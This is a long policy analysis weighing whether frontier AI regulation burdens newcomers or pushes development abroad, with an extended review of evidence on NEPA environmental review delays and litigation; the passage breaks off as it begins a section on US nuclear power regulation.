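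In *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024), Maxwell Tabarrok argues that well-drafted rules will not last, because governments favor groups that are already organized. Environmentalists won a powerful statute in NEPA, for example, but oil and gas projects later obtained exemptions from it that solar and wind farms lack. The LessWrong author 1a3orn makes the same point in a short story in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*. In it, a small group that wants to study how models work cannot get a permit for computing power, while defense contractors and the big laboratories fill in a form designed around their usual requests. The agency was founded to reduce extinction risk, but its staff now follow procedures that do not fit the group.

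### Careful countries slow down and others do not

In 1a3orn's story about relocation, a hit film about AI killing everyone frightens the United States into shutting down its laboratories. Researchers leave for India and Australia, and China continues its work. Within one to four years the world is back where it started, except that the work now happens in places that care less about safety. The safety research Americans did on weak models in the meantime proves useless. 1a3orn wrote the stories to illustrate patterns and did not expect these exact events.

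Others in 2023 applied the idea to milder rules. Casado (2023), in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, told the Senate that licensing would give domestic incumbents an advantage and risk ceding American leadership to China. TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* reported that Thierer doubted China would follow the same rules. The argument also applies between companies. If a conscientious laboratory spends three months on a required risk assessment because it treats it as a real investigation, and a careless one copies last year's text in a week, the rule helps the careless laboratory get ahead.

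Small delays would add up. If the careful country leads by a year, a new generation of models takes nine months everywhere, and approval adds three months in the careful country only, that country's lead is gone after four generations. But this happens only if developers have to wait for approval before continuing, and no American or European law now requires that. 1a3orn's scenario is poor evidence about procedural burden because it involves a ban, which is a substantive rule.

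The example also assumes that followers advance without help. In early 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training, according to The Batch, Ng's newsletter. Followers who learn from the leader's models will slow somewhat when the leader does. China also has its own rules, and Kahn (2026) points out in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that those on data labeling and AI-generated content are stricter than America's.

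A single rule is also unlikely to both entrench the big American laboratories and drive the work abroad. If a rule applies to everyone who sells in a market, as the EU's does, a laboratory cannot escape it by moving, and established firms can benefit from whatever protection it gives. If it applies only to work done inside a country, firms can escape it by moving and then undercut the incumbents that stayed.

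### Advocates who already expect capture

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, answered Tabarrok in the comments on the post. He said that supporters of regulation against extinction risk already knew that regulation often goes wrong or serves the industry. They still wanted to try because they thought the danger was even greater without it. He compared this to operating on a patient who will probably die without surgery.

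Kokotajlo did not want more regulation in general, but he wanted at least a set of reporting duties. Companies would tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could build artificial general intelligence in secret. They would also publish what goals and limits their systems are meant to have and why they believe the systems have them, so outsiders could see how weak the reasons were. SB 53's regular summaries of internal risk resemble the first duty, though they go to the state rather than the public. Reports like these cost little and don't require companies to get permission, so incumbents have less to exploit.

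Kokotajlo shared some of the critics' fears. He thought policy was moving toward tests and mitigations that the largest companies could shape, which would produce a "selective pause" that did not restrain the firms that most needed to pause. This concern was part of why he left OpenAI. He thought a plain pause would be harder to corrupt than a complicated rule, though he did not expect a plain pause to happen.

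Richard Ngo, another participant, replied that supporters had written very little about how capture might make AI more dangerous. Ngo also distrusted the surgery argument, because if someone believes that everything is doomed, the futures worth protecting are those in which that belief is mistaken, and a drastic intervention could do great damage in those futures. Much of this disagreement depends on how likely disaster is without regulation. A rule with an even chance of capture may be worth the gamble if the likelihood is 80%, but the harm from a captured regulator matters far more if it is 10%.

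### What the view predicts

If this view is right, we should expect fewer new companies to reach the frontier after rules take effect and more to sell themselves to larger firms. Expensive computing power would concentrate the industry even without rules, so the change should be greater where the rules apply. We should also expect large firms to resist exemptions for small ones. The amount of training worldwide should stay about the same, with a growing share in countries that have lighter rules.

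The view that procedure favors large firms would be weaker if new competitors kept entering under the rules, or if large firms lobbied to weaken the rules for everyone. The claim that it sends work abroad would be weaker if developers stayed put after several years of stricter law, or if other countries adopted similar requirements. A clear fall in total development, with market shares and locations unchanged, would support the view that procedure slows the whole field.

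## The view that narrow rules for the largest developers do neither

Several lawyers and policy researchers conclude that a rule covering only the largest developers would barely slow them, because a few reports cost them little, and would not burden newcomers, who would be exempt. Governments would also learn things about advanced AI that they otherwise depend on companies to volunteer.

### The 2023 proposal and its warnings

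An early version of this view appeared in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), whose 24 contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and think-tank researchers. They wanted governments to help develop safety standards, require developers to register and report, and have a way to enforce the standards. They also considered requiring a license to deploy a model, and perhaps another to develop one. But they thought that only the riskiest activities could justify licensing, and that applying it to the models of 2023 might impose burdens out of proportion to the danger.

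They suggested starting with an exemption for models trained with fewer than about 10²⁶ operations, which would exclude startups with small models. Developers can calculate the number of operations before training begins, and anyone who can buy enough computing power to reach the threshold can probably afford to comply. For new entrants that did need a license, they suggested government subsidies toward the cost.

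They acknowledged that any cost imposed on developers slows innovation, all else equal, and that badly drawn rules might burden research on making AI safer. Licensing could concentrate power in the companies that held the licenses, and regulators who relied on those companies for expertise might come to share their views. They also warned that developers might move somewhere with lighter rules, and proposed regulating which models people in a country can use, since customers are unlikely to emigrate to use a different model. They tentatively expected the benefits to outweigh these drawbacks, partly because small firms could build on a large model with more confidence if its developer had already dealt with the main dangers.

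### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan keep the narrow focus but base coverage on a developer's spending. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A newcomer without $1 billion to spend is exempt, however capable its model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan draw the idea from finance. American law regulates drugs one product at a time, because a drug takes years to develop and rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory. It regulates many financial companies as companies, because a lapse inside a bank can make a safe product dangerous overnight. They think AI laboratories are more like banks. A spy could steal a secret algorithm, or an employee could sabotage a safety system, and a law that covered only the properties of models would miss both.

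Covering the company rather than each new model also avoids disputes over when an altered model becomes a new one. These could otherwise arise with every update, because laboratories constantly retrain and combine their models. A covered company could report at regular intervals on any major new capability it had found, and again whenever it took a step likely to produce a large jump in what its models can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan reject dangerous behavior as the test for coverage, partly because a company could then avoid coverage by not looking for danger.

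A laboratory might try to stay below the $1 billion threshold by splitting its research budget among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat commonly controlled companies as one, and that such a split would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier.

A spending threshold of $1 billion a year addresses much of Appenzeller and Perault's objection that tests based on development costs catch startups. The spending test is better suited to finding the riskiest work, and the states' revenue test to sparing companies that cannot afford to comply.

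Neither test limits how heavy the duties are. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face, endorse no point on it, and say they may disagree with each other about the details. Nuclear-style inspection of five companies could greatly slow frontier development without applying to any startups. The claim that narrow rules do little harm therefore depends on light duties as well as a high threshold.

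### Accepting the law on offer

In June 2025, while New York's RAISE Act was awaiting the governor's signature, the law professor Peter Salib argued for light duties of this kind in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (Salib, 2025). He disagreed with Frazier, Ball and the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who all accepted that advanced AI could cause a disaster but had opposed actual bills aimed at preventing one.

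The bill then applied to companies that spent at least $100 million on training. Salib thought that the few startups with budgets of that size could afford to write down a safety plan and follow it. Covered companies would choose their own safeguards, private parties could not sue, and the bill capped penalties at $10 million to $30 million. He did not dispute the critics' complaints, but he thought they would rule out any law, since every law contains some vague terms, every regulator is short of staff, and every fixed cost is harder on small firms. He thought the likely alternative to a decent state law was a worse one or nothing, since Congress showed no sign of acting.

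Salib also doubted that state laws would come to conflict, arguing that legislatures find it easier to copy a good law than to invent an incompatible one. New York later copied California's wording, in an act less demanding than the one Salib defended, but Illinois added audits.

### What governments would learn

In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock argue that governments should avoid strict rules for now and spend heavily on being ready to make them. Under their strategy, taxpayers would bear nearly all the cost, and the burden on AI companies would be negligible. An agency that has received reports for years will know how to read them and keep them secure, while one that starts in an emergency is more likely to leak trade secrets and impose clumsy, excessive rules. A small reporting burden now could therefore spare companies a larger regulatory burden later.

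Their main example is a federal rule, proposed under President Biden and later abandoned, that would have made developers of the most advanced systems report their safety test results and security measures. They estimate that about five companies would each have sent the government one email every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the content and frequency of the reports, but no company that the rule would have covered objected to the basic idea.

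Emailing a summary of tests takes less work than running them, though the leading laboratories run many of them anyway. Strange Loop Canon's blog post *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* disputes an estimate that safety rules add only 1% to 2% to costs, on the grounds that outside evaluators cannot work in isolation and that coordinating with them slows a laboratory's own experiments. This is a better objection to audits than to periodic summaries of tests that a company has already finished.

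Winter and Bullock's argument also exposes a weakness in the current American laws. They think state governments generally cannot store detailed reports securely or make much use of them, and would leave both tasks to a federal agency. States can reasonably require companies to publish less sensitive documents for academics and journalists to examine. California's law requires companies to publish frameworks and to send the state summaries of internal risk. By this argument, the summaries may be less useful than the frameworks.

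Dickens (2026), in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, expects little direct benefit from such rules. He wants an international ban on superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe. Most frontier companies already publish safety frameworks, which he considers badly inadequate. He shares the concern that once the law makes companies follow their frameworks, they may write ones that require little of them. He cannot see what advance notice of large training runs would achieve by itself.

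Dickens supports weak rules anyway, mostly for their indirect effects. Published test results and whistleblower protections make the public more likely to hear about alarming behavior in time to demand a pause. Officials will also need to know who can build advanced AI before they can restrict it, and a weak law may make politicians more comfortable with a strong one.

Dickens admits that the evidence for this last step is mixed. The best research he found was a 1983 review of experiments on the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who agree to a small request become more willing to agree to a large one. The results were inconsistent and sometimes showed the opposite effect. The experiments also studied individuals, so they are a weak guide to legislatures. Dickens can think of weak laws that were followed by strong ones and of others that led nowhere, and where a strong law did follow,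 a change in public opinion might have caused both. Weak rules could even reduce the demand for strong ones, because politicians can say they have already acted. That possibility is also a problem for Salib's argument for taking the law on offer.

### Waiting until AI can do the paperwork

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier 2026) proposes another design, an "automatability trigger", under which a duty takes effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work at an acceptable price. O'Keefe and Frazier observe that AI systems will increasingly be able to test other models, monitor for incidents and draft reports to regulators. Cullen O'Keefe, one of the lead writers of the 2023 proposal, and Frazier, the critic of the RAISE Act, place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over regulating AI.

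In their example, a law fines anyone who exports a model's trained parameters without authorization if the model cost more than $10 million in computing power and would make it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a pathogen. The ban is a substantive rule, and the procedural burden is finding out whether it applies. That requires testing, much of it now done by human experts, which a large company could afford but a small one might not. The law would therefore take effect only one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test existed. The test would have to wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless models, miss no more than 1% of dangerous ones, cost no more than $10,000 per model and be available to every covered firm on fair terms.

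The fee would be at most 0.1% of the computing cost of any covered model. A revenue threshold protects newcomers by exempting them, whereas this clause would keep them subject to the duty but cap its cost. The clause would also give AI companies a reason to build compliance tools, because they would know a market was coming.

The error rates are worse for small firms than they look. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 tested models are dangerous. A test with 1% errors in each direction would flag about 10 of the dangerous models and about 10 of the 990 harmless ones, so half of the flagged models would be harmless. The sample clause requires the test to produce a readable summary for human review, so the developers of those harmless models would again need expensive experts.

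O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that automation cannot shorten a fixed wait, such as a six-month delay before a company may release a model's parameters. This is a serious limit, because a fixed wait is the kind of requirement most likely to delay a release. A dangerous capability might also arrive before the tool that tests for it, so the law would not yet be in force when it was needed. They accept that the decision to run this risk depends on whether a legislator is more afraid of regulating too early or too late.

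### Thresholds go stale

Any rule that relies on a fixed threshold has to cope with a changing industry. Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch projects that about 30 notable models will be above that line by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Maldonado, of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that a line meant for a handful of systems will come to burden developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk and will miss some models that do. Developers can now train a small model to imitate a large one, keeping much of its ability with a fraction of the computing power.

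Cheaper chips are a reason to raise the computing-power threshold, because they let smaller companies cross it, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they get more ability out of the same computing power. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a threshold that falls by formula as models improve on standard tests. That would keep up with the danger, but it would also cover developers with smaller and smaller budgets, which undermines the assumption that every covered developer can afford to comply.

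A revenue test solves part of the problem. Two hundred models may pass 10²⁶ operations by 2030, but one company may account for many of them, and the three state laws impose their full duties only on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Cheaper computing alone cannot bring a startup under those duties. The objection is much stronger against the EU's act, which has a lower computing threshold and no minimum revenue. However, the act lets a developer argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the European Commission can amend the threshold without new legislation.

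Financial tests can fail too, because any exemption that protects harmless newcomers will also protect a dangerous one. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months after the legislature passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model. Winter and Bullock note that the final training run for its underlying model apparently cost less than $6 million. Even if that run was only a tenth of the true cost, the total would have been under $60 million, so the law would not have covered the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test could miss a cheap and capable model in the same way. They reply that the most advanced laboratories will still pose risks of their own, but they concede that they have no very good answer for dangerous systems behind the frontier.

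### Duties grow

Winter and Bullock would have an agency define which models the law covers and update the definition regularly, which would help keep thresholds from going out of date. But the agency could also widen the definition. Anderljung and colleagues warned of "regulatory creep", in which officials gradually count more capabilities as dangerous until the rules overburden developers. Early drafts of SB 1047 contained an easily updated definition. Winter and Bullock think its sponsors probably added the fixed $100 million test, which quickly made the bill obsolete, to reassure startups.

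LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes a compromise in which Congress writes a basic definition and an agency updates a more technical one. The agency cannot override the statute, so Congress could use the basic definition to set an outer limit, such as a minimum revenue.

The duties can also grow. Some worry that a regulator with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that elected officials can supervise the regulator and that the power to collect information is not easily abused. Yet they also call audits "the next step" once reporting is established, and Illinois has already taken that step. Dickens supports weak rules partly in the hope that strong ones will follow. Companies that fear reporting rules will lead to licensing are therefore right about what some supporters want, but legislatures may not go that far.

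Salib answers that Congress can still override state laws if bad ones multiply. That offers limited reassurance because Congress passes few laws. Winter and Bullock count only 27 bills that became law in 2023, and use the figure to argue that a broad federal ban on state AI laws would be hard to undo. Getting Congress to remove state duties that had grown too heavy would be just as hard.

### How to tell whether the view is right

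If narrow rules do little harm, the delays and buyouts that critics of procedure expect should not appear. Companies nearing $500 million in revenue should grow past that threshold without hesitating, and the number of companies with full duties should rise only as more become very large.

The view also predicts a benefit, which will be harder to observe. At some point, something in a company's report should lead an official to open an investigation, warn the public or rewrite a rule. If years of reports go unread, the rules may still impose little burden, but there will be little reason to have them.

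The view would be weaker if an audit delayed a release, or if lawmakers passed a series of amendments extending the full duties to companies they first exempted. A disaster caused by an exempt developer would also weaken it, by showing that the rules imposed little burden because they left out a company they should have covered.

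## How much environmental review delays and reshapes projects

AI laws are too new to confirm or refute either side's predictions, but environmental review under NEPA began in 1970, and researchers have since timed the reviews, counted the lawsuits and checked which projects opened. They mostly agree on these figures but disagree about how much faster and cheaper American building would be without the reviews.

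### How long reviews take

The usual figure for how long an environmental impact statement takes is 4.5 years, the average time from an agency's notice that it will prepare one to its final decision, for reviews finished between 2010 and 2018. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, published the newest official figures in *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). By the same measure, the average for 2021 to 2024 was 3.8 years.

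A few reviews that last more than a decade pull the average up, so the Council prefers the median, the time within which half of the reviews finish. The median fell from 3.5 years to 2.5 between the same two periods. The Council has also begun to measure reviews only up to the final statement, which leaves out the wait for the decision. By that measure, the median was 3.6 years in 2019 and 2.2 in 2024. The 2.2-year median isn't comparable to the older 4.5-year average, which also includes the wait for the decision.

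Wind and solar farms tend to get through review faster. *How Long Does It Take?*, from the research institute Resources for the Future, covers the large wind, solar and geothermal plants that finished a NEPA review between 2009 and 2023. Reviews took 27 months on average for the 32 solar projects that needed an environmental impact statement (EIS), and 45 months for the 16 wind projects that did. Only three geothermal plants needed an EIS. Another 13 needed only an environmental assessment, which is a shorter study, but eight of the 12 with usable dates still waited more than a year.

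The formal review is only part of the wait for solar projects. Of the 21 projects with a known application date, 12 spent over two years in preparation before the formal review began. After approval, nine of 24 took at least four more years to start operating, or had still not started by the end of 2023. Resources for the Future thinks NEPA questions probably lengthened the preparation stage, so the official figures miss some of the delay NEPA causes. The years after approval are more likely due to money, construction and grid connections.

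### How many projects end up in court

How common NEPA lawsuits appear depends on which decisions are counted. John Ruple and Kayla Race estimated in 2020 that opponents challenge about one NEPA decision in 450, but almost all NEPA decisions are categorical exclusions, which few people would bother to contest.

Bennon and Wilson (2023), in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, studied 355 large energy and transport projects that completed an EIS between 2010 and mid-2018. They searched legal databases for suits over each project and recorded its status as of fall 2022. Opponents sued over 28% of the projects (100) before construction, and in 89 of those cases they alleged a NEPA violation. Litigation rates varied widely by project type.

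| Type of project | Number | Share that faced a lawsuit | Average length of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 22 | 64% | 2.4 years |
| Pipelines | 18 | 50% or 56% (the article gives both) | 2.1 years |
| Light rail | 16 | 50% | 5.1 years |
| Wind | 13 | 38% | 3.6 years |
| Transmission lines | 42 | 31% | 3.8 years |
| Highway improvements | 71 | 20% | 7.1 years |
| New highways | 31 | 26% | 9.6 years |

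Projects with short reviews tended to attract more lawsuits. Bennon and Wilson think part of the reason is whose money is at risk. A solar developer with private investors wants an answer quickly and may prefer defending a thinner study in court to spending years improving it. A highway department spends public money and can keep revising its study. Bennon and Wilson admit they cannot separate this effect from the engineering differences between a solar farm and a highway.

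The suits also don't concentrate on the projects that do the most environmental harm. Light rail drew suits more than twice as often as highway improvements did. People sue over effects near their homes, and a judge in a NEPA case asks only whether the agency studied the effect the plaintiff complains about. No one in the case has to weigh the desert habitat lost to a solar farm against the coal the farm would replace.

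The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favors faster building, worked with the law firm Holland & Knight on *Understanding NEPA Litigation*, which examines 387 cases that reached the federal appeals courts from 2013 to 2022. Agencies won about 80% of them. An average of 4.2 years passed between the publication of a review and the end of the appeal (3.9 years in energy cases). Nonprofit groups brought 72% of the challenges, and ten organizations brought 35%.

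Those 4.2 years are longer than a typical lawsuit because they are counted from when the agency publishes its review, before anyone has sued, and because cases that reach an appeals court are the slowest. According to Liscow, the median suit takes 18 months if it fails completely and two and a half years if it succeeds on some point, both before any appeal. Construction can also continue during a suit unless a judge orders a halt or the developer decides to wait. Resources for the Future's *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court* found that four of the 12 solar projects that opponents had challenged after an EIS were already operating when the appeals courts ruled.

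The Breakthrough Institute takes the agencies' 80% success rate in court as proof that most suits delay projects and change little. The law professors David Adelman and Robert Glicksman, who studied cases from 2001 to 2015, found that environmental groups won more often than other plaintiffs, and inferred that the groups pick their cases on the merits. Agencies may also win because they have spent years preparing their documents to withstand a judge's review, in which case a high success rate partly measures the procedural burden.

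### Other causes of delay

Most energy projects never go through a full review. Adelman calculated that 95% of those built between 2010 and 2021 either avoided federal regulation or had only a streamlined review, according to The Regulatory Review's *Is it Time to Reform a Landmark U.S. Environmental Law?* He also found that nearly all disputes over wind and solar take place at the state level. The Clean Air Task Force's *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026) reports that 91% of energy-related federal actions qualified for a categorical exclusion. Resources for the Future estimates that projects that went through NEPA review supplied only about 10% of the solar capacity and 3.7% of the wind capacity added from 2010 to 2023.

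This is good evidence that NEPA did not hold back most of the wind and solar building of the 2010s. It is less informative about long transmission lines and pipelines, which have more trouble avoiding federal land. Nor does it show that NEPA was harmless to developers who stayed off federal land, since some may have chosen other sites to escape it. A private project can also fall under NEPA for a minor reason. *The Costs of Federal Permitting* (Bagley 2026) gives the example of a builder who puts gravel in a wetland, which requires a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. The permit triggers NEPA, historic preservation review and sometimes the Endangered Species Act.

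Connecting to the grid is a separate, large obstacle. The Environmental Law Institute's *An "Abundance" of Questions* cites a Berkeley laboratory's finding that developers built 19% of the projects that requested a connection between 2000 and 2018, and withdrew more than 70%. Some of the withdrawn requests were probably speculative, so not every withdrawal means a power plant was lost. *Resources*, the magazine of Resources for the Future, lists developers' finances as another obstacle. The company behind the Blythe solar project in California went bankrupt in 2011, the year after the government approved the project, and the buyer had to seek a new approval because it wanted to use a different solar technology.

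State rules can hold up a project after the federal government approves it. The Casa Diablo geothermal plant in California was delayed by about seven years when a labor organization challenged the air emission limits in its local permit. In April 2025, a solar farm in Iowa that had needed only the shorter federal study was still waiting for the state's supreme court to decide a neighbor's lawsuit.

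Adelman and three co-authors conclude that delays come mainly from thin resources, inexperienced staff and poor coordination among agencies. The Center for Progressive Reform, which defends environmental regulation, also holds that reviews are rarely the primary cause of delay. Even if both are right, review could add a year to a project without being the largest cause of delay, and a shortage of officials holds up a solar farm only because the developer needs their approval.

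### Why cause is hard to establish

Resources for the Future compared wind and solar projects that opponents challenged in court with those they didn't. Opponents had sued over 12 of the 32 solar projects and eight of the 16 wind projects with an environmental impact statement. The suits helped to end three projects and seriously delayed six more. But among projects operating by the end of 2023, the challenged ones had taken an average of 41.2 months to go from approval to operation, compared with 40.9 months for the others.

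The near tie comes from two opposite results in a sample too small for statistical analysis. Challenged wind farms took about 16 months longer than unchallenged ones, while challenged solar farms took about 15 months less. The challenged solar farms were probably faster because most of the suits targeted projects that the Interior Department had fast-tracked in 2010, whose developers had to start building by September 2011 to qualify for federal loan guarantees. The comparison also leaves out projects that were never built, where a suit would have done the most damage.

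Bennon and Wilson included projects that failed. By the fall of 2022, fewer than half of their 355 projects were operating and sponsors had formally cancelled 14%. Projects that opponents had sued over were more likely to be cancelled, even after controlling for project type. But a weakness such as poor local support may cause both the lawsuit and the cancellation. Differences between projects may also explain why those in states with strict environmental laws of their own were less likely to be cancelled. Sponsors there may have proposed only projects that already had strong political backing.

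Fear of lawsuits distorts the comparison further because it lengthens even the reviews that nobody challenges. Courts usually accept an agency's judgment about an effect it studied, but are much less lenient about an effect it left out. Agencies respond by trying to study everything, which is called litigation-proofing. Most of the 423 environmental impact statements (EISs) that state highway departments drafted in the summer of 1971 were under 15 pages long. Between 2013 and 2018, the average final EIS was 661 pages long, plus 1,042 pages of appendices. In a 2010 survey, Forest Service officials often ranked the likelihood of litigation above the likely environmental impacts when deciding whether a project needed an EIS.

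A hypothetical example shows how much this can distort the comparison. Suppose every review would take two years if nobody could sue. Once people can sue, agencies spend an extra year on every review to make it harder to challenge in court. Opponents still challenge one in three projects, and each of those takes another year. A researcher who compares the two groups will find that the challenged projects took four years and the others three, and will conclude that lawsuits delayed the average project by four months. The right to sue actually added sixteen months, because it also lengthened every review by a year.

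Projects that nobody proposed are the hardest to count. Agencies completed 1,776 environmental impact statements in 1976, 577 in 1984, and between 120 and 167 a year in the 2010s. Some of that decline came from new exclusions and from agencies learning to design or divide projects so that no part would count as significant. Some of it must also come from projects that were never built, but no record separates those from the projects that avoided a full review.

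Bagley, who reviewed this research for a conference in November 2026, concludes that federal permitting is a substantial drag on infrastructure, but that no reliable estimate of its size exists. He adds that even a full repeal of the permitting laws might speed projects up less than people expect, because officials would keep doing some of what the laws now require. He thinks the evidence shows that most of the burden comes from the defensive steps that agencies and developers take in case they end up in court.

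### Projects that change or disappear

Review and litigation can change what gets built as well as when. In 1972 a judge halted the Century Freeway in Los Angeles after the state had cleared a third of the route. The state settled in 1979, and its promises included new housing that it expected to cost $300 million. The original budget for the whole freeway had been $500 million. The freeway opened in 1993 at a cost of about $2.2 billion, though inflation accounts for part of the increase. To keep opponents from suing, planners of Boston's Big Dig highway tunnels signed more than 1,500 agreements to offset the project's effects. Alan Altshuler and David Luberoff, who wrote a history of such projects, attribute half of the Big Dig's total cost to those agreements.

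Highway costs give a rough idea of the national effect. Leah Brooks and Liscow found that inflation-adjusted spending per mile of interstate more than tripled between 1956 and 1993, while the prices of labor and materials hardly changed. Routes became more winding and used more bridges and other structures. After 1970, but not before, richer areas got more expensive roads, which fits the idea that residents had learned to demand changes. NEPA took effect in 1970, but a broader environmental movement emerged around the same time, and several other environmental laws soon followed. Construction productivity also fell over the following decades, for reasons economists still debate.

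The Quechan Tribe won an order halting the Imperial Valley solar project in the California desert. The developers sold it within months, and the new owner moved it to nearby farmland. The company behind Panoche Valley agreed to build a smaller plant because environmental groups could otherwise have kept appealing. The developers of Topaz and California Valley set land aside for wildlife and paid for research on endangered species. In four other solar projects, environmental or tribal concerns raised during the review itself led to smaller sites and lower capacity.

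Some of these changes are what NEPA's supporters want. A solar farm on old farmland may be better than one on a site that a tribe holds sacred. Liscow notes that after NEPA passed, inner-city highways were much less likely to follow the destructive routes in earlier plans, though he doesn't credit NEPA alone. Looking at the permitting system as a whole, Liscow (2025) judges in *Getting Infrastructure Built* that American environmental results are not particularly good, given how slow and expensive building is.

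Other projects are never built. Cape Wind, a 468-megawatt wind farm planned off Massachusetts, won in court but still failed in 2015. According to American Affairs' *The Permitting Trap*, wealthy shoreline landowners had brought more than two dozen suits over 14 years, and by the end the project's finances had collapsed.

Nobody measures well how much environmental review reshapes projects. Developers often make concessions in settlements or in private talks with people threatening to sue, and agencies don't publish each project's concessions or what they cost. Bennon and Wilson want agencies to start doing so. Until that happens, the evidence on reshaped projects will consist mostly of case studies, which tend to cover the worst cases.

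### What the reforms changed

In 2023 Congress amended NEPA in the Fiscal Responsibility Act. The act set deadlines of two years for an EIS and one year for an environmental assessment, imposed page limits, and let project sponsors go to court when an agency misses a deadline. It told agencies to consider only reasonably foreseeable effects. It also shielded the Mountain Valley gas pipeline from environmental lawsuits. Bennon and Wilson expected these changes, except the pipeline provision, to have a marginal effect on the courts, because most of them concern how agencies prepare documents and few concern what a judge may demand.

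The Supreme Court went further in *Seven County*, a case about an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. It held that the agency did not have to study the extra drilling and refining the line might encourage. It also said that courts need not cancel a project's approval over a gap in its EIS unless there is reason to think a fuller study might have changed the decision. If lower courts apply that rule broadly, plaintiffs will find it harder to halt projects over such gaps.

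In February 2025 the Trump administration's Council on Environmental Quality withdrew the regulations that had governed reviews since 1978 and left agencies to write replacements. The Interior Department adopted emergency procedures that allow 14 days for an assessment and about 28 for an EIS on certain energy projects, though not on wind or solar. In June 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed deadlines, page limits and more exclusions for its own reviews, which it called "minor changes" (Guillén 2026, *EPA floats changes to NEPA implementation rules*). Johansson (2026), in *Proposed NEPA Revisions Draw Divided Responses*, found no sign by late November that the agency had finalized the proposal. The law professor Dan Farber (2026), in *What’s Left of NEPA?*, describes the law as dramatically weaker than it was three years ago.

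Reviews got shorter up to 2024 by every official measure, but the 2023 amendments cannot explain much of the change. Most of the fall in the median came between 2019 and 2021, before Congress acted. The Council on Environmental Quality warns that agencies began many of the statements they finished in 2024 before the reforms, and that it had too little data to test the two-year deadline. Its figures also end before *Seven County* and the 2025 changes. The Clean Air Task Force found that the page limits coincided with real but modest cuts in the length of energy reviews.

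A shorter review may also be easier to challenge in court. Plaintiffs who sued over the Interior Department's fast-track projects complained that haste had led to inadequate studies and too little consultation with tribes. Such suits nearly stopped after early 2014. The low success rate may have discouraged plaintiffs, but Resources for the Future suggests that officials and developers had also learned to choose less sensitive sites and to consult local groups and tribes earlier.

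Bagley thinks that deadlines and shorter periods for filing suit will do little, and that only reforms that reduce the risk of losing in court will make much difference. The wind, solar and geothermal cases support him on filing periods, since plaintiffs filed 22 of the 27 federal suits within 120 days of the decision anyway. The U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), which two Republicans and two Democrats introduced in September, has sections on both review timelines and judicial review.

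### Which features produce the delay

The Department of Energy spent an average of $5.8 million on each environmental impact statement between 2003 and 2012, a small sum for a power line or refinery that costs hundreds of millions. NEPA causes long delays because it combines the paperwork with a required approval, lawsuits by outside parties and the risk that a court will order work to stop.

A project can't proceed until its environmental review is finished, so anything that slows the officials also slows the project, including a vacant post, a dispute between two agencies or a change of government. Nuclear plants must also wait for a federal license, and a data center is subject to review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) if it needs a federal permit.

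Reviews grow because outside groups can sue, so agency staff have to write for the most determined critic they can imagine. The threat of a lawsuit also gives opponents bargaining power. The developer of Panoche Valley, for example, gave up part of its plant as a concession to groups that had not yet won anything in court.

How much a developer loses from a lawsuit depends on whether a judge halts the project. Federal agencies reported an average of 115 NEPA suits and 32 injunctions a year between 2001 and 2013, so developers who were sued faced a realistic risk of being stopped. When no judge ordered a halt, developers could sometimes keep building, as four of the solar companies did, but the Imperial Valley project was enjoined and lost its site. A company with borrowed money and hired crews may make large concessions to avoid even a modest chance of an injunction.

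Like environmental review, the American frontier AI laws require documents, but they don't make developers wait for government approval or let outside parties sue. In Europe, the Commission's power to withdraw a model could hurt a developer as much as an injunction, but a rival or campaign group cannot get a judge to order a withdrawal by finding a gap in the paperwork.

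## Whether regulation stopped nuclear power in the United States

Nuclear power is the example people give most often of procedure halting a technology, and Heninger of AI Impacts relied on it when he argued that regulation could hold back AI. American reactors faced the same sources of delay as environmental review. A utility needed one federal permit to build a plant and another to run it, opponents could contest both, and safety requirements kept changing during construction. After 1978, utilities ordered no new reactors for decades. It is harder to attribute this to the requirements, because in the same decade electricity demand weakened, interest rates rose and the industry's own management got worse.

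### From boom to halt

Nuclear plant costs would probably have risen under any regulator, because the boom began with prices that the vendors could not sustain. In 1963 General Electric offered to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, expecting to lose money but attract customers. Westinghouse made similar offers, and the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars on them, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's official history. Utilities bought 20 reactors in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Many of the new plants had capacities of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, though the industry had run none much larger than 200.

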